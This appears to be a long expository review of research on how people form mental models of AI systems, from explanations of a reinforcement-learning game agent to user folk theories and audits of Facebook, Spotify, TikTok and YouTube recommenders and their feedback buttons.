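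At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither, but those who had seen only one kind did not.

Their predictions did not improve in the same way, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. On four of them, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations were right anyway. On some of the others, where the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, no group did better than guessing, even with explanations. On three decisions, the people with both kinds of explanation did worst and those with none did best. Some had tried to take account of everything they had seen, when a simple rule about health would have worked. However, the decisions varied so much in difficulty that the study could have missed gradual improvement.

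During training, the agent made some of its moves at random, and some of these hit its own allies. The resulting penalties became part of its estimates and stayed there after the random moves stopped, so it predicted heavy losses from harming allies even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia. Only eight students noticed it, and all eight had seen the reward bars. The agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option, so its moves alone revealed little of this. Even a student who noticed the problem attributed it to a fear of what future maps might contain, rather than to the agent's training.

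Newer studies only partly agree. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted an agent's next action, read a single explanation and predicted again. One kind of computer-written explanation made them significantly more accurate than no explanation did, and about as accurate as explanations by human experts. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared explanations of why an agent would not take certain actions. Users studied nine examples, then predicted the agent's behaviour in other situations without help. Those who had seen an existing type of explanation were right 69% of the time, and the newer types made no significant difference.

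The timing of the explanations may account for some of the disagreement. The 2025 participants had just read an explanation when they made their second prediction. Anderson's students predicted each move before seeing the explanation for it, and the 2024 participants had no explanations during the test, so both groups had to apply what they had learned to new cases. An explanation may help people with the current decision without giving them a model they can apply to others. Kulesza and colleagues suggest explaining a system continually as people use it, much as some robots show their teachers what the robots have learned so far.

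### What people believe about Spotify and Netflix

Users of commercial services rarely get a lesson like the one AuPair's listeners had, but many have used these services for years. In *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, Ridley (2024) surveyed and interviewed 19 Spotify users in Canada and the United States, most of whom listened on most days, and compared some of their beliefs with what outsiders know about the service. Eleven thought that algorithms alone made their recommendations. Seven of the others believed that human staff also play a part, which is correct according to Ridley.

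When he asked which of 22 factors influenced their recommendations, 95% of respondents rated what they listened to as very important, and 89% rated how often they listened to it that way. Only 68% said the same of pressing "like". Cen's participants seemed to assume the reverse when they pressed the buttons. The two findings are compatible, because a person can think that listening matters most and still press a button to send a deliberate message.

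The Spotify users gave less weight to other people's behaviour. "The only cues that it's getting are the ones that I'm feeding it," one said. This user was wrong, because Spotify uses collaborative filtering, which recommends music based on what people with similar tastes have played. About a third of the group thought their feelings while listening were an important influence. Spotify says it does not collect or infer emotions, but the only evidence for this is its own statement.

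Ridley sorted users' beliefs about Spotify into seven folk theories, and one person could hold several, even contradictory ones. Some people thought that Spotify followed their instructions, others that it pursued its own aims, and others that they and the algorithm shaped the recommendations together. The other four theories were that Spotify watched users, exploited their data, hid how it worked and understood their feelings. In *Folk Theories of Algorithmic Recommendations on Spotify* (2020), Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues found two main theories in Costa Rica. One treated Spotify as a social being that watches its users, and the other as a machine that users can train.

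Studies of other services differ on how well users understand them. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues interviewed 40 users of services such as Amazon, YouTube and Netflix, and credited them with an "intuitive and sophisticated understanding" (*How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, 2021). Ngo, Kunkel and Ziegler interviewed ten regular Netflix users and found confusion and even superstition (*Exploring Mental Models for Transparent and Controllable Recommender Systems*, 2020).

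The disagreement is partly about how much detail to expect. All ten Netflix users had the same reasonable outline, in which the service collects data, builds a profile of the user, compares users or films, and recommends something. They became unsure when they had to add details. One thought that her Facebook friends' viewing affected her recommendations. Several borrowed their explanation from Amazon, which tells shoppers what other customers bought together. This led some to think they had little control, since they could not change what other people had bought. Even a computer science researcher who worked on decision support systems did not know what Netflix meant by a "91% match".

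Neither set of interviews tested these beliefs against a working recommender. One Netflix user thought her thumbs-up ratings counted for more than her viewing because she gave so few of them. Some recommenders might work that way, but she had no evidence that Netflix did. Researchers have had to run audits to measure whether the buttons on a commercial feed have much effect at all.

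## Guessing the rule behind a ranked social media feed

Unlike people who press "like" to steer a music service, many Facebook users in the mid-2010s did not know that an algorithm was choosing the posts in their News Feed, the list of updates on the site's main page. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Twenty-five (62.5%) believed that everything their friends posted appeared in the feed.

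Most of these 25 people thought they had missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some drew wrong conclusions about their friends, and found this out only when the researchers showed them the posts Facebook had left out. Seven had assumed that certain friends never posted, and a few thought a friend had left Facebook. One participant had never seen a particular friend's posts and concluded that the two of them weren't close.

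The 15 people who knew that Facebook ranked their feed used the site more actively than the others. They visited it 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the rest, and all of them had used at least one setting to adjust their feed. They had not been members noticeably longer, and they had about as many friends. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all.

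Eslami and colleagues conclude that people have to engage actively with an algorithm to discover that it exists, and that seeing its output is not enough. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who already suspects a filter has more reason to look for its settings. The better evidence comes from the seven participants who ran a Facebook page or group, all of whom knew about the ranking. Facebook told them how many people each post had reached, and the numbers varied in a way that was hard to explain without a filter.

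Later surveys asked different questions, so they do not show how far awareness has spread. In a 2018 Pew survey (Fortune, 2018), 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others did not. The Lisbon Council cites a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in five EU countries, in which 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds.

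### Ten theories of the News Feed

The researchers had shown participants the missing posts with a tool called FeedVis. One screen set everything a user's friends had posted beside what Facebook had shown. Another sorted friends into "rarely shown", "sometimes shown" and "mostly shown". As participants looked through these screens, they tried to explain the patterns, and a second paper, *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), sorts their explanations into ten folk theories. They include the following, as described in Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing "folk theories"*:

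- **Personal Engagement:** the more a user interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts she sees.
- **Global Popularity:** posts with more likes and comments reach more people.
- **Format:** plain text reaches more people than a photo or video.
- **Control Panel:** the feed follows the user's settings, such as her choice to hide horoscopes.
- **Fresh Blood:** new friends get extra exposure.
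- **Eye of Providence:** Facebook sees everything about its users and is ultimately unknowable.
- **Randomness:** Facebook shows some fraction of each friend's posts, picked by chance.

The hints in FeedVis, which the researchers call "seams", let people develop theories quickly and make plans based on them. One participant proposed the Fresh Blood theory to explain why a recent friend was in the "mostly shown" column, a column that ordinary Facebook users could not see. But the hints revealed only the results of the ranking, so they could prompt a theory without showing whether it was true.

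When asked how they would change what they saw, participants used only the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories. Most of the other theories suggest few ways to influence the feed. Someone who believes that Facebook picks posts at random, for instance, has no reason to try. Eight of the 40 participants could think of no way to influence their feed. Months later, 21 of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email said they had started trying to, mainly by changing settings or how they interacted with friends. Some had become choosier about pressing "like" and others pressed it more, but the researchers did not measure whether any of these changes worked.

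A theory can also spread without anyone having seen much evidence for it. From late 2017, Facebook users copied and pasted a warning that a new algorithm limited each feed to about 26 friends, and that commenting on the warning would get around the limit. Facebook denied this in *No, Your News Feed Is Not Limited to Posts From 26 Friends* (2019). Commenting may still have seemed to work. If interacting with friends brings more of their posts, as many of Eslami's participants had observed, the comments could have changed people's feeds even without a limit.

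Researchers continue to collect such theories. Users interviewed for *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) believed that feeds ignore the emotional content of posts. Outsiders still find it hard to check whether these beliefs are right. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, the company's public description of the current ranking, lists some of the signals the ranking uses to predict whether a person will scroll past a post. One signal, unlike anything in the ten theories, is how many posts of the same type, such as videos, the person has seen in the past hour.

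### Twenty-five rankings with known rules

In January 2026, Popowski and colleagues avoided the secrecy by writing the ranking algorithms themselves. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned about 50 to each of 25 algorithms. The posts were all about politics and came from real Twitter feeds. Each showed its text, date, and numbers of likes, replies, retweets and views.

The experiment had three main phases:

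1. **Exposure.** Participants studied a ranked feed for at least a minute and tried to work out what the algorithm was doing. It began with 12 posts, six from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and they could add more.
2. **Training.** They saw ten pairs of posts and chose which one the algorithm would place higher. After each choice they learned whether they were right.
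3. **Testing.** They did the same for 30 new pairs, without feedback. Guessing would give 50% on average.

Afterwards they described in their own words how they thought the ranking worked.

Popowski and colleagues tested their own theory that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. They derive these conditions from three steps in forming a mental model. The user has to recognise the things the algorithm responds to, combine those things into one idea, and apply that idea as the algorithm would.

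- An algorithm is **available** if its underlying concept comes to mind easily. Likes appear on every post, and people already associate them with social media.
- It is **compact** if it reflects a single concept. Several features can count as one if people naturally group them, as they do with likes and replies under "engagement".
- It is **aligned** if the algorithm and the user apply the concept in the same way. An algorithm that makes many errors fails this condition, and so does one that judges something people disagree about, such as humour. The term has nothing to do here with whether an AI shares human values.

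Four of the 25 rankings illustrate the theory:

| Ranking | What it put first | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | The most toxic posts, as judged by a deep learning model used in content moderation | None |
| First-person pronouns | Posts with the most words such as "I" and "my" | Available |
| Split quality | Well-written or badly written posts, depending on whether a post had more likes than the median | Compact |
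| Caring | The most caring posts, as judged by a model that often got political posts wrong | Aligned |

The pronoun ranking needs only a word count, while the toxicity ranking depends on a large neural network. The theory still implies that people should find the toxicity ranking easier to predict, because extreme hostility stands out and hardly anyone reads a post looking for pronouns.

People were right 85% of the time on average for the five rankings that met all three conditions, and 54% for the other 20. The two groups did not overlap, with accuracy at 79.6% for the hardest of the five and 61.6% for the easiest of the 20. Rankings that met only one or two of the conditions were not reliably easier to guess than those that met none.

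People's descriptions of the rankings differed even more. Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of participants with a fully compliant ranking described it correctly or nearly so, against less than 1% of the others. Their count of 125 such people would be closer to half of the roughly 250 that five groups of 50 imply, but the gap is very large either way. People whose description matched the ranking completely applied it correctly 97.5% of the time.

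An unreliable algorithm could also make people give up a correct idea. One participant suspected that the feed ranked news above opinion, which was essentially true. But because the researchers had deliberately added errors to the ranking, the participant dropped the idea and had no other explanation for the order.

### Seeing engagement everywhere

When people could not find the rule, they usually guessed one they expected a feed to follow. Among participants whose ranking did not use engagement, 44% believed it did. Another 19% wrongly thought it used the time of posting, and 17% that it favoured one side in politics.

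The 44% probably overstates how readily people would think of engagement on their own. The instructions told participants that this was not the usual social media algorithm, but they also named engagement and posting time as features that "could be involved". A screening question had already made the same point. Still, the belief that feeds rely mainly on engagement is common outside the experiment, including among the young adults surveyed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026).

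The participants came to the experiment with a reasonable belief, which would often be correct for a commercial feed. The code that X, formerly Twitter, published in January 2026 ranks posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, according to PPC Land (2026). In the experiment the belief was often false, but a few minutes of contrary evidence did not always change participants' minds.

More than 50 people said they had added features to their theory after getting practice questions wrong. One began with posting time, then added engagement, then wondered about political content. These people usually listed the features without saying how the algorithm combined them. Such a theory is hard to disprove, because some combination of views, dates and mentions of Trump will explain almost any pair of posts after the fact, but it is of little use for predicting the next pair. People whose description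 was completely wrong averaged 55%.

### Predicting well with the wrong model

Some people with the wrong idea did very well. One woman placed shorter posts higher and got 87% right, even though the algorithm she was guessing ignored the number of words. It took a post's likes, subtracted twenty times its retweets and divided the result by its views.

Someone guessing on 30 questions would do as well as she did about once in 34,000 attempts, so she was probably not just lucky. She probably did well because shorter posts in this collection tended to score higher on the formula. Two people with the pronoun ranking got almost perfect scores by ranking posts from 15 to 17 days ago lower. In all, 8% of participants scored at least 80% while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the actual one.

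Feedback does not reliably eliminate such models. Suppose a person accepts any rule that gets at least eight of the ten practice pairs right. A useless rule, which is right half the time, passes about 5% of the time. But people try more than one rule, and if someone tests ten unrelated useless rules, there is a 43% chance that at least one will pass. That rule will then fail in the test phase. A wrong rule that agrees with the algorithm on 80% of pairs passes about two times in three, and it keeps working in the test because the new pairs come from the same collection.

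A rule like word count stops working when it no longer correlates with the ranking. If long posts began to do as well on the formula as short ones, the woman who used word count would have to guess, even though the algorithm had not changed. Popowski and colleagues saw something close to this in their earlier studies. People predicted a ranking based on likes divided by views better than the theory allowed, and many did so with unrelated rules. When the researchers chose posts in which those rules no longer tracked the ranking, accuracy fell.

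A model based on a correlated signal can also fail as soon as someone acts on it. The experiment's simplest ranking used only likes, but ranking the same pairs by replies would have given the same answer every time, so a participant who believed that replies determined the ranking could have scored 100%. If she posted on that feed and asked her friends to reply, her post would rank no higher unless they also pressed "like". Some of Eslami's participants commented on their own posts to get them into more people's feeds. They may have been right that this worked on Facebook, but they could not have learned it just by noticing that popular posts have many comments.

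These correlations also make the 85% figure harder to interpret. A ranking by writing quality met all three conditions, yet unusually few people described it exactly. People could have ordered 85% of its pairs correctly by putting the less toxic post first, so high accuracy on that ranking does not show that they had recognised good writing as the rule.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence that people can predict some complex rankings is strong. The claim that the three conditions are both necessary and sufficient is harder to assess, partly because alignment is so close to the result it is supposed to explain. Someone who has found the right concept and applies it as the algorithm does will predict correctly almost by definition. The researchers also decided themselves which rankings met which conditions. After the earlier studies, they dropped the ranking by likes divided by views,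 partly because they were no longer sure whether a two-feature rule was compact. They had preregistered their hypothesis and disclosed the change, but a theory is hard to refute if researchers can reclassify cases that don't fit it as borderline.

The experiment also made the task easier than it is on a real feed. Every question compared a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, whereas neighbouring posts on a real feed may have nearly the same score. Participants saw the posts that the algorithm had ranked lowest, which ordinary users rarely do. Eslami's participants lacked this information when they concluded that their friends had stopped posting. Participants in the experiment also found out when a guess was wrong, which users of a real feed do not.

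Real users have the advantage of months or years to form a theory, and they can compare notes with other people. Popowski and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that a personalised feed may be easier to grasp because "it picks what I like" is a familiar idea that may often be accurate. More time may not help much, though, since long-standing Facebook members were no more likely than newer ones to know that it ranked their posts.

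A more basic limit is that none of the 25 algorithms learned during the experiment. The toxicity model had learned from data beforehand, and nothing a participant did affected the order of the posts. The 85% therefore measures how well people infer a policy, not whether they could tell what a feed learns from, how fast it changes, or how to reverse the change.

### What a test on a learning feed would need

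An equivalent experiment would need a feed that changes with each person's behaviour, under an update rule that the researchers wrote and could vary. The feed could count likes for some participants and watch time for others, and within each group old choices could lose influence quickly or slowly. Another group should have a feed that varies at random and never learns, because people readily see adaptation where there is none, as they did with the mood meter. The researchers would also have to ask what everyone believed at the start. In the music experiment by Cen and colleagues, people told to behave as they would on Spotify varied their listening time more from song to song than people told that likes mattered. This suggests that some of the first group already believed that listening time counts.

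The questions would also have to change, because asking which of two posts the feed would currently rank higher tests knowledge of its present policy rather than its update rule. The researchers would have to ask what the feed will show after a series of actions, such as skipping the next ten cooking videos, then carry out those actions and check. At least in the main version, they should not tell participants which answers were right, since ordinary users have to judge from the feed itself. A comparison group that received an explanation of the rule, as half of AuPair's listeners did, would show how much participants could have learned.

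If participants used the feed freely, each would produce different evidence, and some might never skip a video. Popowski and colleagues did not face this problem. The researchers could have everyone go through the same scripted sequence of watching and skipping, or show some participants a recording of another person's session. Either approach would make the evidence comparable but the experience somewhat less realistic.

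A test of whether users understand a feed's ranking rule would have to separate signals that normally go together. People tend to finish the videos they like, so a viewer who thinks the feed counts likes will predict it well even if it counts only watch time. The test would need cases where the two signals conflict, such as a video that someone likes but stops watching after three seconds.

The wrong model that users are most likely to adopt is probably that a learning feed shows more of whatever they just watched. This model predicts the feed correctly most of the time under almost any update rule, so a high score on ordinary questions would be weak evidence that a user has inferred the actual rule. The useful questions are those whose answers depend on the rule, such as how many skips it would take to halve cooking's share of the feed in the earlier example.

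## Training the TikTok and YouTube feeds

Commercial feeds learn from their users, and researchers have run something close to the experiment just described on TikTok and YouTube, using automated accounts instead of people. These audits cannot reveal the update rule, but they can show whether an action changes what an account receives. Researchers can therefore use them to check some of what users believe about the two feeds, including the common complaint that the buttons for refusing videos do nothing.

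### What users think they are teaching

TikTok opens on the For You page, an endless feed of short videos that an algorithm picks for each user. For *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former users between December 2022 and February 2023 about videos they could not get rid of. They recruited people who could name something they consistently tried to avoid, so users who had easily cleared up their feeds were less likely to take part.

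Some participants traced the unwanted videos to a single search. One man's friend had borrowed his phone to look up a health problem, and videos about antibiotics had appeared in his feed ever since. Another participant complained that one search could shape the feed for five weeks. Nearly all of them thought their friends' activity affected what they saw. A few suspected that they had put the phone down while a video was playing and TikTok had counted each repeat as a sign of interest.

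Nine of the 14 participants scrolled past unwanted videos as fast as possible, which was the most common remedy. One reported swiping "really fast" so that TikTok would not wrongly infer an interest in them. Four tried to crowd out the unwanted videos by searching for or commenting on things they liked. Two set up keyword filters, which blocked the listed words but let through videos on the same theme with other hashtags. Only two used the "Not Interested" button. Both had trouble finding it, and one eventually deleted their account.

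The YouTube viewers whom Alvarado and colleagues interviewed thought their recommendations depended on their searches and the videos they had watched. None mentioned how long they spent on a video, although YouTube says it uses this. They brought up subscriptions only when asked, and disagreed about their effect. Some expected more videos on the same topic, while one expected more from that channel only. TikTok users may be more aware of watch time because the app plays one video at a time and using it mostly involves deciding when to swipe.

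### Which signals count

*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) was the first academic audit of how users' actions affect the For You page. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran pairs of automated accounts on TikTok's website. In each pair, one account performed an action, such as liking certain videos, while the other only scrolled. They counted an action as having an effect if it made the two feeds diverge more than the feeds of a pair in which both accounts only scrolled.

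Following a creator had the largest effect. Watch time and likes were close behind, with watch time slightly ahead of likes in the detailed results, although the abstract of Boeker and Urman's paper ranks likes second. They point out that a user can take back a like or a follow but cannot "unwatch" a video.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar audit from early 2025, in which watching had the strongest effect. Playing a video twice had little more effect than playing it once, but playing it four times clearly brought more videos on the same subjects. The participants who blamed a looping video may therefore have been right.

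The 2025 results for likes and follows are harder to interpret. When the researchers requested their accounts' data from TikTok under European privacy law, most of the likes and follows were missing, though the viewing history was almost complete. Ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap, so the recommender may never have received those signals. Some of the 2021 accounts were also flawed because they watched the videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than the others. So it is unclear whether TikTok changed its algorithm between the two audits or the researchers just measured it differently.

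Many users also believe that a like immediately changes what comes next. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested this using viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users. The researchers used an AI model to measure how similar each liked video was to the videos before and after it. If the belief were true, the later videos should be more similar. They found the opposite, whether they compared 10, 50 or 100 videos on each side, and the same was true of shares.

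This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect, but it does not rule out a smaller or slower one. People may tend to press "like" in the middle of a run of similar videos, and the run might have ended even sooner without the like. TikTok's website also loads videos in batches, so it may have chosen the next few before the user pressed anything. A slower effect could take more than 100 videos to appear, and the average participant saw more than 300 in a day.

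### Giving several accounts the same past

*When "For You" Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) examines what happens when a user tries to get rid of a topic. The audit used the phone app instead of the website, and it cloned accounts so that the ones being compared started with the same history.

To clone an account, the researchers recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok's servers as videos were watched and skipped on that account. They then altered the messages to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. TikTok treated the new account as if the same videos had been watched and skipped on it, although none had been played.

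As a check, the researchers took an account that had watched cooking videos and compared it with four clones of that account and three accounts with no history. They requested the next 200 videos for each account without registering any of them as watched or skipped. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original and far more than the accounts with no history.

The main experiment had three phases, each 200 videos long:

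1. **Building an interest.** An account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything.
2. **Rejecting the topic.** The researchers made four clones of the first account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
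3. **Going back.** One clone from each pair carried on as before. The other started watching videos on the topic again.

The researchers did this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, for fifteen runs in total. ChatGPT classified videos as on or off topic using their descriptions and hashtags, and in a test its classifications matched those of human raters at least 94% of the time.

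The feed adapted quickly to the new interests. In phase 1, cooking and sports betting each accounted for 89 of the 200 videos, and fitness for 76. The baseline accounts received 17 cooking videos and only three each about betting and fitness.

A preliminary test with clones of a cooking account gives the clearest estimate of how much skipping videos and using "Not Interested" reduce a topic in the feed. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for clones that skipped it (a 47.5% reduction), and 4.75% for clones that used "Not Interested" (an 84.4% reduction). The last group saw about as much cooking as accounts that had never shown an interest in it. Those clones had also watched every video before rejecting it, so the button outweighed the signal from watching.

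The fifteen full runs were less consistent:

| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Runs in which the topic returned after skipping | Runs in which the topic returned after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A topic counted as having returned if the clone that resumed watching it received significantly more videos on it than the clone that kept rejecting it. These returns therefore do not show that TikTok forgets a rejection without renewed watching. The test could also miss smaller returns. If the rejecting clone received 10 videos on the topic out of 200, the other would have needed about 25 for the difference to count.

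The lower numbers for "Not Interested" and for sports betting may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. An account can only go back to watching videos that the feed still shows, and there were few betting videos to begin with.

Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that real users would get the same results. Their accounts had a single interest, rejected it every time and never took up a new one. The researchers also stress that a button can have a statistically significant effect and still disappoint its users.

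The average participant in the study by Masood and colleagues saw 332 videos a day. At the rates from the preliminary test, a user would see roughly 100 videos a day on the topic if she kept watching them, 53 if she skipped them and 16 if she used "Not Interested". Someone trying to avoid weight-loss videos, as one of Vera and Ghosh's participants was, may well feel that the button does not work if she still sees 16 a day.

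### YouTube's buttons

Two studies tested YouTube's controls in 2022 and reached very different conclusions about its "Not interested" button. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports a randomised trial for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, using data from 22,722 volunteers. Each volunteer installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. When they clicked it, the extension secretly pressed one of YouTube's own buttons or, for a control group, none. The researchers then measured how often YouTube later recommended similar videos.

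In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four themes, such as left-wing politics or criticism of religion. It then tried one method of getting rid of such videos, repeating it 40 times. The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults about the same methods.

| Control | Respondents who knew of it | Users' average rating (out of 5) | Reduction in the topic on the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Unwanted recommendations prevented (Mozilla) |
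|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 4.10 | 49% | 43% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 3.76 | 77% | 29% |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 3.42 | 88% | 11% |
| Dislike | 94% | 2.52 | 30% to 45% | 12% |

Much of the difference between 88% and 11% is probably due to how the button was used. The automated accounts pressed it whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers rejected all sorts of videos and otherwise used YouTube as usual, which may have included watching more of the same. An occasional press may have little effect against a long viewing history, just as a few skips did under one of the two rules in the cooking example. The studies also measured different things. Mozilla looked for videos similar to the rejected one, while Liu and colleagues measured a whole topic's share of the homepage.

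In the audit by Liu and colleagues, none of the controls reliably affected the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a video while it plays. Someone could clear a topic from her homepage and still see it beside the videos she watches.

Liu and colleagues note that users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", the opposite of what their audit found. But the users' ranking agrees with Mozilla's trial, which was closer to everyday use. Users may also have judged "Don't recommend channel" by its label. After the automated accounts used it, rejected channels made up at most 2% of the homepage, although other channels on the same topic still appeared. It is one of the few controls whose effect users can easily check.

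DataEthics.eu's *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that 39.3% of respondents to Mozilla's survey felt that YouTube's controls made no difference. Mozilla concludes that they are right, but this overstates its evidence, since the best control prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations.

Users might understandably believe that these controls don't work. Tubefilter (2022) reports that 39% of recommendations were bad in the control group, compared with 35% with "Not interested". To tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence, a user would have to judge about 1,200 recommendations with the button and as many without it. Even the more effective controls let some unwanted videos through. One volunteer deleted a video from their watch history about a grandmother who ate cookie dough, and was still getting videos in the same style three months later.

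Users may also want something the buttons are not meant to do. A YouTube spokeswoman said in response to Mozilla's report that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. The automated accounts came close to filtering out a topic anyway, but few people would press a button as persistently as those accounts did.

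### Common beliefs and the evidence

The conclusions below apply to TikTok and YouTube as they were when the researchers tested them. Mosnar and colleagues warn that audit results often hold only briefly, and the viewing histories Masood and colleagues studied predate the change in ownership of TikTok's American business.

| Belief | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Swiping away quickly reduces a topic on TikTok | Supported | Skipping cut cooking videos by about half in the preliminary test by Kaplan and colleagues |
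| Leaving a TikTok video looping brings more like it | Supported | Playing videos four times had a clear effect in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues |
| TikTok's "Not Interested" button does nothing | Contradicted | It cut cooking videos by 84%, but some remained, and topics returned in 5 of 15 runs when the account watched them again |
| Liking a TikTok video immediately brings more like it | Contradicted | The videos after a like were less similar to it than those before; a slower effect is possible |
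| YouTube's controls do nothing | Contradicted | Both YouTube studies found effects, though some were small |
| "Don't recommend channel" removes that channel from YouTube's homepage | Supported | Rejected channels made up at most 2% of recommendations in the audit by Liu and colleagues |
| A single search can fill a TikTok feed for weeks | Untested | The accounts in the cloning audit searched for a topic, but they also watched many videos about it |
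| Friends' viewing affects a TikTok feed | Untested | None of these audits gave its accounts friends |
| Reporting a TikTok video sends a stronger signal than other buttons | Untested | None of these audits reported videos |

The belief about searches would be fairly easy to test. The cloning method copies watching and skipping but not searches, so the researchers could first make two clones with the same history, then run a single search on one of them and play the same videos on both.

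### The comparison a user cannot make

To find out whether a button works, a user needs to know what her feed would have contained if she had not pressed it. Kaplan and colleagues could see this from a clone that had the same history but behaved differently. An ordinary user has only one account with her history, so she can only compare her feed before and after pressing the button.

That comparison can hide a control's effect. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, some accounts watched left-wing political videos and then only refreshed the homepage. The topic's share of their recommendations rose from 20% to 34%. A user in the same position who pressed a button that kept the share at 20% would have seen no change and concluded that the button did nothing.

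It can also make a useless control look effective. Masood and colleagues sorted videos into 100 groups by content and identified the five groups each user spent the most time on each day. On average, about four of the five were different the next day. A user who rejects a topic on Monday and sees none of it on Tuesday may therefore credit the button with a change that would have happened anyway.

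Opening a second account would not solve the problem, because it would lack her history. She could try to train two new accounts in the same way from the start, but chance would still make their feeds differ. Boeker and Urman found that about two-thirds of the posts differed between two accounts with the same settings, even when both were used only for scrolling. She would need to count hundreds of videos on several pairs of accounts to tell the effect of a button from this variation.

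She could instead use one account and alternate between weeks of rejecting a topic and weeks of watching it. But the feed each week would still reflect what she did the week before, and the company might change the algorithm in the meantime.

Mozilla did not need clones because it assigned buttons at random to thousands of people, so differences in their histories would tend to average out. Users who compare notes online also draw on many accounts, but they choose their own tactics, much as the listeners did in the music experiment by Cen and colleagues. Those who look for a "Not Interested" button may be the ones whose unwanted videos were already hardest to get rid of. If so, their reports would make the button seem less effective than it is.

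## Rewarding and punishing a learner

Audits can show that a button changes a feed, but TikTok and YouTube keep their update rules secret, so outsiders cannot say exactly what the system learns when someone presses it. Experiments with virtual dogs and simulated robots avoid this problem because the researchers wrote the learner's rule themselves or fixed its behaviour in advance. People in these experiments watch a learner act and then reward or punish it, much as someone might give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up. Their feedback reveals how they expect the learner to use it, and the researchers can compare this with how a given rule would use it.

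### Two ways to use praise

Suppose a dog gets a biscuit for stepping towards the house. The dog could treat the biscuit as something to get more of, or as a sign that the step was right. Ho, Littman and colleagues turned these possibilities into two models of a learner in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015). Ho, Cushman and colleagues developed the models further in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

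A reward-maximising learner adds up the feedback it expects over time. It gives each action a value:

Q(*s*, *a*) = *f*₀ + γ*f*₁ + γ²*f*₂ + …

Here *s* is the learner's situation, such as the tile the dog is on, and *a* is the action. The feedback for that action is *f*₀, which runs from −1 for the worst punishment to +1 for the best reward. The terms *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the feedback the learner expects for its later actions, if it chooses them as well as it can. The discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later feedback count for less. The learner picks the action with the highest Q.

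An action-signalling learner uses feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants:

P(π\* | *h*) ∝ P(π\*) × ∏ P(*f*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, π\*)

Here π\* is a policy the teacher might be trying to teach, and *h* is everything that has happened so far. P(π\*) is how likely the learner thought that policy was at the start. The last term is how likely the teacher would be to give feedback *f*ᵢ for action *a*ᵢ in situation *s*ᵢ if she wanted that policy. ∏ means the learner multiplies these terms for every past step *i*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner then picks the action most likely to be right.

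With the settings in the 2019 paper, praise of +0.5 multiplies the odds that a step was right by about 2.7, and a scolding of −0.5 divides them by the same factor. Silence leaves them unchanged. If the learner starts with equal probability on every policy, praise for one step doesn't change its estimates for any other step.

The two learners behave alike in a single-step task, such as pressing a lever, but they can behave differently when a task has several steps and the learner can go back to an earlier one.

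### A loop through the garden

The 2015 experiments used a square garden of nine tiles. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are flowerbeds. The dog starts at the bottom left and should go up twice, then right twice.

In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs make one move apiece, covering every possible move. After each move, they gave feedback on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues added up the feedback each person gave for the six moves of a loop that went up the path, along the top, down through the flowerbeds and back to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20. A loop with a positive total is a positive cycle, a series of actions that earns a learner net reward without finishing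 the task.

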